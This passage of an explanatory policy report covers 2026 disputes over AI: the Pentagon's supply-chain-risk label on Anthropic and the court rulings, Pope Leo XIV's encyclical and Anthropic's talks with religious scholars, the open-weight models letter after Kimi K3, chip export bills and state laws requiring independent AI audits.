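| Outcome | Judge struck down the designation on 27 August | Judges upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September |

In California, Judge Lin blocked the designation in March and struck it down in August. By then the government had retreated from its main claim, that Anthropic might reach into deployed models through a back door. It argued instead that it did not trust the company, citing its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the designation unlawfully punished Anthropic for speech. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

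The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the department reaffirmed that designation in June.

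In September, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company trains restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail on a lawful mission.

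Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this definition stretched the word beyond what Congress intended. Anthropic argues that, because every supplier arranges how its product works, the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", much as the trade groups had feared. The Pentagon's defenders can reply that the law still requires a risk to national security, and that most suppliers do not reserve the right to refuse lawful missions.

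Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, as it had reversed three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. The designation upheld in Washington remained in force, so contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The ruling did not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

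## Pope Leo's encyclical and the technology industry

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, which sets out his views on AI. Catholic theologians had already taken Anthropic's side against the Pentagon, and Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who had backed SB 1047 in 2024, spoke at the presentation. Leo wants strong laws on AI, so companies that favour binding rules could hope for an ally who leads 1.4 billion Catholics. But he disagrees with Anthropic about war, work and what Claude is.

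### What Leo wrote

Leo signed the letter on 15 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*. *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's answer to industrial capitalism, defended workers' right to organise and to earn a living wage. By choosing that anniversary, Leo presented AI as a comparable upheaval in who works and who owns things.

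The new letter has five chapters and 245 numbered points (LaPresse, 2026) and runs to roughly 42,000 words. Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel want to reach heaven and make themselves powerful, and their project collapses. Nehemiah gets the people of Jerusalem to rebuild their city together. Leo asks the people who make, fund and use AI which of the two they are working on.

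Leo starts from human dignity. In his view, people have a conscience and can love and take responsibility, while an AI system can only imitate these things. A chatbot might write a good letter of condolence without ever having lost anyone. Leo thinks this difference will remain however good the models become. He also criticises transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits through technology, as a "purely technical form of salvation", because he regards those limits as part of what makes people great.

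Leo writes that work is "a requirement of the human condition" as well as a source of income. In passages quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed*, a New York Times report, he says that a technically advanced society that employs only a small part of its population would force the rest into inactivity and damage social peace. He treats data and algorithms as new forms of property, and wants patents, data and technological infrastructure to benefit everyone, not only the few who now control them.

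The word "disarm", which Leo applies to far more than weapons, drew the most attention. Scientific American explains that he wants to free AI from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". A company that has never sold anything to an army could therefore still need disarming if its control of the technology lets it make decisions that belong to the public. At the launch, Leo said he had chosen the word deliberately and compared the task to the Church's long campaign against nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because the Church wants nuclear weapons abolished, while Leo calls AI a "valuable tool".

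Pope Leo condemns the use of AI in warfare. He considers traditional just-war theory, the Church's tests for when and how a state may fight, inadequate for autonomous weapons. He says people must not hand deadly or irreversible decisions to machines, and The Decoder quotes him as writing that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable".

Leo wants strong laws and independent oversight from governments. He doubts that companies can solve the problem by giving their models better values, because a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". In August he told a group of Catholic lawmakers not to "abdicate" to the technology.

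### Olah's speech

Vatican officials invited Anthropic because it seemed to put ethics first. Cardinal Michael Czerny asked Dario Amodei, who declined, and Olah went instead. These details come from Elizabeth Dias's New York Times investigation, as summarised by Hale (2026) in *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV’s AI Encyclical*. Christopher Hale writes a newsletter about the pope and openly sides with him.

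Olah began by admitting that every frontier lab, including his own, works under pressures that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He listed the need to make money, the need to keep up with the best research, geopolitics, and "pride and ambition". He wanted critics outside the industry who would tell the labs when they were failing, because even sincere people give way to such pressures. His full remarks are in Olah (2026), *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*.

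If good intentions aren't enough, neither are voluntary commitments. Because a lab can ignore its critics, the natural conclusion is that someone outside the lab should have the power to stop it. Olah did not draw that conclusion. He named governments, churches and scholars among those who should "push events in a better direction", but he mentioned no law. Futurism reported that he wanted these groups to intervene and set rules, which goes further than his published remarks.

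He then put three questions to the Church. The first was how to support people if AI displaces labour on a very large scale, and how to share the gains with poor countries when a few rich ones develop the technology. He said no mechanism for this exists. The second was what a good life would look like for families once AI is everywhere. The third, which Leo had already answered, was about the nature of the models.

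### The dispute over machine consciousness

Leo writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and have no moral conscience. Olah told the audience that his team, which studies what happens inside Claude, keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this meant.

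Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible. A state functions like fear if it affects a system's behaviour the way fear affects a person's, for example by making it avoid a threat. Whether the system feels anything is a separate question. Leo had declared that question settled, but Olah, speaking in front of him, left it open and asked for "ongoing discernment".

Four months later, the public learned that Olah had nearly skipped the launch. According to the Times, he saw an advance copy a few days beforehand, was alarmed by Leo's position on consciousness, and proposed withdrawing. He went ahead because he felt responsible for voicing his concerns, as The Catholic Herald relayed in *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch*. Two participants told the Times that he and his colleagues then privately urged the pope's advisers to take the possibility of machine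 consciousness seriously.

This was unlikely to be an attempt to edit Catholic doctrine, though Hale treats it as one. Leo had signed the letter on 15 May, and The News International's *Could AI be conscious?* places the lobbying after Anthropic's delegation had reached the Vatican for the launch, when there was probably nothing left to edit. The request the two participants described was also more modest, since advisers can take a possibility seriously without changing a published text. It is still fair to call it lobbying, because a company with a commercial interest in how people regard its product was privately pressing its view on the staff of a pope who had just rejected that view.

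Anthropic declined to discuss the Vatican conversations, according to The News International. But Olah told Dias, "We don't know if AI models are conscious," and said he was "genuinely uncertain" and cared only about reaching the right answer. He thinks people should avoid harming models if there is a chance that they suffer. Anthropic already lets Claude end conversations with abusive users.

Olah's research is unlikely to settle the disagreement. He looks for patterns inside a neural network and compares them with findings from human neuroscience. This counts as evidence of a mind only if a mind is a kind of computation, which could run on silicon as well as in a brain. Leo believes that love and responsibility come from living in a body and growing up among other people, and that a pattern in a network could therefore never be enough. Some scientists also doubt the method for non-religious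 reasons. Dias reported that they compare it to looking at billions of hieroglyphics and declaring what they must mean.

None of this has much bearing on the laws the companies were fighting over. SB 1047 would have made a developer liable for critical harm whether or not its model felt anything. Critics worry that talk of independent, possibly conscious models lets developers avoid blame. Leo's position that only people can be responsible rules out that excuse. Anthropic has not used it in any legislative dispute so far, and in 2024 it proposed that developers share liability for catastrophes.

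### Meetings with religious scholars

Olah's visit to Rome was part of a longer effort to consult religious scholars. In late summer 2025 he began looking for a Catholic theologian who would be a "safe person" to ask about AI consciousness. The philosopher Peter Singer put him in touch with Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America known for his work on the moral status of animals. Over the next year Anthropic held meetings and calls with dozens of scholars. Dias interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had taken part, including Catholics, evangelicals, Jews and Sikhs, for an article that The Indian Express (2026) ran as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*.

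According to Dias, Anthropic wanted to use the meetings to raise the possibility that Claude might be conscious and to learn how to train it to behave well. The company brought in a Catholic priest to help with the second aim, according to an earlier Times article excerpted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Anthropic Wants Claude to Be Moral. Is Religion Really the Answer?* The National Catholic Reporter reported that 15 Christian leaders at one meeting learned how the company builds and trains its models and gave advice on the ethics it should teach them.

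A participant in one meeting said some Anthropic employees did not want to rule out that they were making "a creature to whom they owe some kind moral duty", while others did not find that way of thinking helpful. The account, reposted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*, also describes senior staff becoming visibly emotional about how far things had gone. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer who sat beside Olah at a dinner in April, concluded that his hosts were relating to Claude "like a conscious being".

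The dinner was at an expensive San Francisco restaurant, and guests went home with a mug and a bound copy of the document that sets out Claude's values. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained on X that Anthropic had wined and dined religious leaders while making them sign nondisclosure agreements. The agreements seem to matter much more than the meals. Many participants had to sign them, and they covered Anthropic's unpublished research. Technology companies commonly protect such research, and the agreements did not stop 20 people from talking to Dias. But Olah had told the pope that the labs needed informed critics, and critics are of limited use to the public if they cannot repeat what the company showed them.

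Other companies were courting the Church. Before the encyclical came out, representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon visited Leo and then held a longer conversation at the French embassy to the Holy See, Aleteia reported. The site did not report what they asked for, but speculated that they wanted the pope on their side or at least "off their backs". The quality of this outreach seems to vary. Hale recalls meeting one frontier lab's main contact for Catholics, who did not know what an encyclical was and kept referring to Pope Leo XII.

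### The industry's reactions

The New York Times called Silicon Valley's response "fairly muted". Most of the people who did respond picked out the part that concerned them.

David Sacks said that the pope "rightly warns" that AI must serve human dignity, but argued against the regulation Leo wants. If governments gain sweeping power over AI in the name of safety, he asked, what will stop them from using it to censor and spy on their citizens? The question is reasonable because the Pentagon had recently punished Anthropic partly over its ban on mass surveillance. But his argument is much stronger against some forms of oversight than others, since his worry is about governments controlling AI for their own ends. An outside auditor who checks whether a company has tested its model for bioweapons risk does not gain the power to read anyone's messages.

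Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and runs the payments company Block, reposted the encyclical's passage on data and algorithms as property with the comment "yes". His approval suggests that the encyclical could help accelerationists as well as the safety-minded camp, since accelerationists also argue for wide access to AI. Leo, like both camps, fears concentrated power, and he applies that concern to companies as well as states.

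Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft start-up Boom, wrote "Bad take from the Pope". Jeremy Nixon, a former Google researcher who co-founded a group house for AI developers in San Francisco, doubted that the letter would affect Silicon Valley at all. He told the Times that it read like the policy papers governments and think tanks had been passing around for years, and that the Church could not have an independent position on AI "because they don't understand it". Olah had argued in Rome that it is a mistake to leave such questions to computer scientists, because deciding what character a model should have is also a matter for philosophy and religion. Nixon's complaint that the letter was unoriginal is better founded, at least on policy, because strong laws and independent oversight were familiar proposals by May 2026. Legislators who already wanted these measures might see their familiarity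 as an advantage.

Two of the most quoted attacks on Leo are poor evidence of how the industry received the encyclical. In autumn 2025, well before it appeared, Marc Andreessen mocked a post in which Leo had invited AI builders to make systems that reflect justice and respect for life. Andreessen deleted his reply within hours after people criticised it. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, reportedly used the word "antichrist" for critics of AI progress, naming Leo and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, and advised Vice-President J. D. Vance not to listen to the pope about AI. Aleteia reports these remarks second-hand and gives no date for them, so they may not have been a response to the encyclical either.

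### Where Anthropic and Leo disagree

Anthropic is closest to Leo on regulation. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and soon after the encyclical Amodei called for binding federal rules. However, Leo's demand for independent oversight fits SB 1047 better than SB 53, because only the earlier bill required outside audits. Leo would also object to how Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior. The company writes Claude's values itself, with advice from scholars it chooses, which looks a lot like morality determined by a few. Even if Anthropic consulted more faiths, it would still make the final decision.

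Leo and Olah share a fear about jobs but differ on the remedy. If an AI system replaced a 45-year-old insurance clerk, and a fund paid for by AI companies gave her her full salary until she retired, that would meet Olah's first concern, support for displaced workers. Leo would say she had still lost something the fund could not replace, because he thinks people need work to mature and find fulfilment. It would matter to him whether the insurer should have replaced her at all. Olah acknowledged that people are worried about the future of their work and asked the Church to help imagine how they could flourish, but he did not suggest that Anthropic should build fewer systems that do people's jobs.

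Leo and Anthropic agree less about war than it appears. Catholic scholars told the courts that Anthropic's refusal to allow lethal autonomous warfare fits Catholic teaching, but Amodei refused because Claude was not yet reliable enough. That reason would weaken if Claude became more reliable, whereas Leo objects to machines making lethal decisions at all. Anthropic also accepted other military uses, including offensive cyber operations, which is hard to reconcile with Leo's letter condemning the use of AI in warfare. Futurism accuses the company of wanting it both ways, and on this subject the accusation has some merit.

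Leo and Anthropic also differ on ownership, which Olah discussed only in terms of sharing AI's gains. Leo wants the patents, data and infrastructure themselves to benefit everyone, while Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. Leo is also concerned with who makes the decisions, which a company could keep entirely to itself even if it shared its profits generously.

### The charge of "Vatican-washing"

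Critics call what Anthropic might gain from the encyclical "Vatican-washing", a term modelled on greenwashing that means borrowing the Church's moral authority to make a company look better than it is. Anthropic had plenty to gain, since the Pentagon had blacklisted it and it was competing for market share. Aleteia notes that the company's commercial interests are directly involved in the questions Leo raises. Gizmodo makes a milder version of the charge, describing Anthropic's investment in the welfare of AI models as "part moral soul-searching, part marketing".

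The account of Olah's near-withdrawal counts against the harsher view that his company only wanted the photograph. A company with that motive would not have considered giving it up over a paragraph about consciousness, and its chief executive would probably have accepted the invitation. Olah also told the audience that his own company's incentives could lead it astray. These facts suggest that he meant what he said. They don't show that the Church was wise to invite him, because a sincere guest can still benefit from the host's reputation.

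Paolo Ruffini, who works on communications for the Vatican, has defended the decision, arguing that dialogue is better than silence and that the Church's tradition is strong enough for it to talk to companies without being captured by them. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, thought Olah was "probably the right person" in the industry to choose, according to the center's *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*. The published text is good evidence for Ruffini, since Leo thanked Olah by name at the launch but left paragraph 99 as it was. A harder test would come if Anthropic opposed a law that followed from the encyclical and Vatican officials had to decide whether to criticise a partner in public.

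### Pledges, appeals and effects

The Vatican had tried voluntary commitments before. In February 2020 Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life had sponsored, and promised to follow principles such as transparency and impartiality. Four years later Microsoft opposed SB 1047 without breaking that promise, because the principles did not commit it to any particular law. That also made them easy to sign. Leo has called for enforceable law, which would require more of companies than the Rome Call did.

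In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez appealed to President Trump instead. Their open letter urged him to support useful AI tools but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Both men had advised Trump on religious matters, so they could reach an audience that would ignore Anthropic. Many safety researchers draw a similar distinction between tools and autonomous machines.

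Some Catholic writers have connected Leo to the later debate about slowing AI down. Wysocki (2026) pointed out in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that he had spoken of an "AI pause" long before September 2026. On 4 June, ten days after the encyclical, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro warned in a post that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and discussed a pause or slowdown in development. The National Catholic Register linked the two events in its headline, *Anthropic Urges 'Pause' or 'Slowdown' of AI Development After Leo's Encyclical*, but reported that the post did not mention the encyclical. Any influence on Anthropic's call for a slowdown is therefore conjecture, since Clark and Favaro based their warning on Claude's growing abilities, which would have worried them even without the encyclical.

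It is unclear whether the encyclical changed any company's position on a bill or any legislator's vote. Anthropic offers little evidence either way, because it had endorsed SB 53 and refused the Pentagon's terms before Leo published anything on the scale of *Magnifica Humanitas*. The theologians who supported the company in court also filed their first brief in March, two months before the encyclical. Better evidence would be a company that had opposed mandatory audits and then accepted them, citing Leo, or a lawmaker who gave the encyclical as a reason for crossing party lines.

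The clearest change of mind on record was among the scholars Dias interviewed. Many had come to Anthropic's meetings sceptical that an AI model could have feelings or self-awareness, but many left ready to take the idea seriously, and a few were persuaded.

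## Open-weight models, chip exports and a trade group exit

Twenty-five technology organisations published an open letter on 24 July 2026 urging the US government, on business grounds, not to restrict open-weight models. More than 200 others signed in the following weeks, including OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic did not. In September Anthropic left one of the industry's main trade groups over exports of AI chips. Most companies took the side that suited what they sell, though that explains OpenAI and Google less well than the rest.

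### Kimi K3

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, at a much lower price. American businesses had already been moving to cheap Chinese models. Within days, officials in Washington were again discussing how to discourage their use.

Most of the ideas dated from 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. Officials had considered adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, which would probably have required American companies to get a licence to use the labs' models. They had also discussed an executive order that would let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal liability. Advisers who feared slowing innovation had blocked some of these plans, but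 several of them had since left.

The government could also discourage companies from using Chinese AI models without banning them. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described the method in a post reproduced in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off."

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers to many questions. A company might distil its own large model into a small one that runs on a phone. A competitor could distil the same model through thousands of accounts opened under false names, and would get much of its ability without paying for the research. The Washington Examiner's *White House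 accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes Kratsios as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

Moonshot credited K3's performance to changes in its architecture. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Jensen Huang disputed this account.

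Kratsios defended ordinary distillation and open models, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions only for covert copying on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government testers found K3 performed well below other frontier models at cyber tasks. So by the time the letter appeared, the administration's public complaint was mainly about theft.

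### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter, and Meta was among the first to sign. Huang shared it in his first post on X. The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which anyone can read and modify and which now supports most of the internet. They argued that open models let a business use a cheap specialised model for routine work, pay frontier prices only for hard problems, keep control of its data and avoid depending on a single supplier.

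They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrow legal and commercial remedies. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot, and that wider use of open models could help Nvidia sell chips.

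Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories. PPC Land reported 77 by 27 July, and Willison (2026) reported 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. Microsoft's August copy lists more than 270, including Amazon, Intel and Elon Musk's SpaceX.

OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, but did so over the weekend after the launch. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July Greg Brockman had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", without directly opposing a ban.

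Signing required little of either company. The letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model, and its signatories accept action against unlawful copying, which matters to companies that sell closed models. Researchers at Fudan University say that OpenAI and Google were already working with Anthropic against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Amodei's reply

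Anthropic's absence led critics, including David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dario Amodei replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

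He argued that a ban would do nothing about his two main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army. The other is that criminals will use a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A rule about which models American businesses may use would hardly deter them.

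Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to put them through safety tests before release.

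Chip controls and action against distillation would both help Anthropic against cheaper competitors, and Anthropic was the alleged victim of Moonshot's copying. Amodei may still be sincere, since he opposed chip sales to China well before K3 appeared. In January he compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). But the two proposals are not evidence that Anthropic puts safety before profit, because both goals favor the same policy.

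Mandatory testing would bind Anthropic too, although it would be harder on open models. Suppose two models can both give useful help with making a dangerous virus. The developer of the closed model might pass by blocking such requests and monitoring users who try to get around the block. The developer of the open model has to assume that somebody will remove the block, so it may have no way to pass. Applying the same test to both kinds of model could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market. Amodei would answer that the different results reflect a real difference in risk. He cited research, some of it Anthropic's, on training methods that might make open models safer.

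A more serious difficulty is that American tests would not bind Moonshot. Amodei accepted that testing would need to be global and include China, which he thought possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Until China agreed, mandatory tests could hold back American open models while people kept downloading Chinese ones.

There is better evidence for his other two proposals. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A week later, Reuters reported that safeguards against distillation had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese lab (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost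 all its overseas computing.

These details came from unnamed people familiar with the companies, but they fit Amodei's claim that Chinese labs depend on American chips and models. Z.AI also offered some evidence against him that same week, when it released a smaller model and said its new design let it match the performance of models about three to four times its size. If that is true, restrictions may push Chinese labs to build more efficient models.

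### Safety and concentration

The central safety argument against open weights is that nobody can recall them. If Anthropic discovers that a customer is using Claude to plan an attack, it can close the account, but a company that has published its weights cannot cut off a user this way. The letter's signatories concede this, writing that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

The signatories reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. A bank's security team could use an open model to search for weaknesses without revealing them to an AI company. Hugging Face, whose business is distributing open models, has said that they can outperform commercial ones at cyber defence. The signatories add that closed models can also fail or be hacked, in ways that outsiders may not notice.

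This reply is stronger for software than for biology. A security team can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it. Amodei argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, but that defending a population would take years even in the best case. Wider access to the same model would not close that gap.

The comparison with open-source software also has limits, because programmers can read code and see what a line does, but they cannot read a model's weights that way. But researchers who study how models work internally do need the weights, and Goodfire, a start-up in that field, signed the letter.

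Amodei found the argument for openness based on competition easier to accept. If a few companies control all the best models, they can raise prices or cut off a customer. When the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the same model, so customers can switch suppliers. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's restrictions was partly about this kind of dependence.

Amodei's best reply, which he later gave Sacks, is that open weights move power to whoever has the most chips. A university may be able to download a frontier model and run it for a few laboratories, but it cannot serve ten million people. This weakens the claim that openness spreads power widely, but it doesn't refute the claim that customers are better off with five possible suppliers than with one.

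Amodei and the signatories disagree less than they appear to. He does not object to open models that lack dangerous capabilities, and they accept protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They differ over what should count as a demonstration. Amodei would act on a laboratory test before release, while the signatories' wording could mean waiting until someone has used a model to do harm. Waiting is reasonable for a harm like a wave of fraud but much less so for a pandemic.

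### Anthropic leaves the trade council

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents 80 companies, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026), which one of its senior vice-presidents gave to the Senate in June. Its members included Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, and it had supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. In early September it asked the congressional armed services committees to remove three bills from the annual defence act:

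- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop companies from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell models to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia bought 1,000 chips and quietly resold 300 to a Chinese lab, investigators would be more likely to find out.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

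Anthropic supports all three bills, and Amodei met Senator Elizabeth Warren in February on the day she announced plans for a chip bill, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In an earlier submission on export rules, Anthropic had described smugglers hiding processors in false pregnancy bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters. On 8 September, Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic was leaving ITI because of the council's efforts to block the bills.

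ITI confirmed Anthropic's reason for leaving. Its spokesperson told Curi that the bills "undermine the American tech stack" and that its members were aligned against them. ITI argued that the bills would damage America's position in world markets, and called an 18-month review period "an eternity". Curi reported Anthropic's support for the bills and its reason for leaving, but quoted no statement from the company.

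ITI (2025) had opposed an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, as "overly broad" a year before Anthropic left the council. Anthropic was therefore objecting to a long-standing policy, at a time when the bills had a good chance of becoming law. It gave up a recent ally whose members included its own investors, suppliers and customers, according to Business Standard's *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon AI safeguards clash*. No other company seems to have followed Anthropic in leaving.

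The bills advanced without ITI's support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 and the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 months before Anthropic left ITI, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs the bills. The White House opposed them in August, Semafor reported. On 3 December the last senator whose approval they needed agreed to include them in the final defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

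Companies' positions on chip tracking also followed their products. In June, six firms that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments backed the Chip Security Act (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). Nvidia and others had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In December, just before senators questioned Huang, Nvidia announced that some overseas customers would have to use its own tracking software.

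### Products and positions

| Company | Main products | Open weights | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Led the letter | Lobbied against the GAIN AI Act in 2025; in ITI |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud computing | Led the letter | Unclear |
| Meta | Social media funded by advertising | Signed at launch | Unclear |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud computing | Signed later | In ITI, which opposes the three bills |
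| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed AI models | Signed later | In ITI, which opposes the three bills |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed AI models | Signed later | In ITI, which opposes the three bills |
| Anthropic | Closed AI models | Did not sign; opposes a ban and wants capable models tested | Supports the three bills |

Nvidia's positions are the easiest to explain by what it sells, since open models and foreign customers both increase demand for chips. Its immediate stakes in China had shrunk, though. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, but told investors to expect nothing more. The AI OVERWATCH Act would largely write existing limits into law, making it harder for a later administration to lift them.

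Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, so they can profit whether a customer's model is open or closed. Meta makes most of its money from advertising and can afford to give a model away.

For Google, OpenAI and Amazon, the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because some members of a trade group may disagree with its position or not care about it. But OpenAI sells much the same product as Anthropic and would also gain if Chinese labs had fewer chips, yet it signed the letter and stayed in ITI. Their products alone therefore cannot explain the difference between the two companies.

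## State bills requiring independent audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to make frontier developers hire outside auditors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law. Later that month the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter proposal, which Anthropic supported and OpenAI and Google opposed. OpenAI had already accepted that states could regulate AI and require audits, but it objected to how often and how deeply outsiders would examine its models.

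### Compliance audits and model evaluations

The word "audit" covers two jobs. A compliance auditor checks whether a company kept its promises and followed the law, while an evaluator judges how dangerous its models are. If a lab's safety plan says it will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, the compliance auditor asks for the test records, and the evaluator judges whether the tests were any good and what the model can do. A lab with a weak plan could pass a compliance audit every year and still have a dangerous model.

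Illinois requires only the first kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reported that these developers must publish a redacted version of each audit report and send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. They must also keep the full report for as long as they deploy the model, plus five years. The yearly audits start in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

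Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the bill's audit requirement as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification, which California's SB 53 does not require.

California's new laws in September dealt with the auditors instead. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary scheme in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI models, and it sets requirements for the organizations' expertise, according to his office. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. A more ambitious earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

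Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Newsom did sign a requirement that month for chatbot developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance with new rules on risks to children, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. For catastrophic risks, California has prepared to make auditors available but has left it to other states to require audits.

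### What Massachusetts would require

The Massachusetts proposal is part of a $575 million economic development bill that also covers housing and e-bikes. The first Senate version only created a commission to consider requiring outside audits, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. On 23 July, Senator Rush offered an amendment to require them. The Senate passed the bill just after midnight, the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported.

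The amendment, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a large developer to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models at least every 180 days. The report would also cover any model much more capable than the developer's released ones, even if it was used only inside the company. The developer would have to hire a compliance auditor once a year, much as in Illinois, and an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and at least every 120 days.

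Under these two deadlines, a lab that updated its risk report only every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year, because it would have to fit an extra one between reports. A lab that updated the report every 120 days could manage with three.

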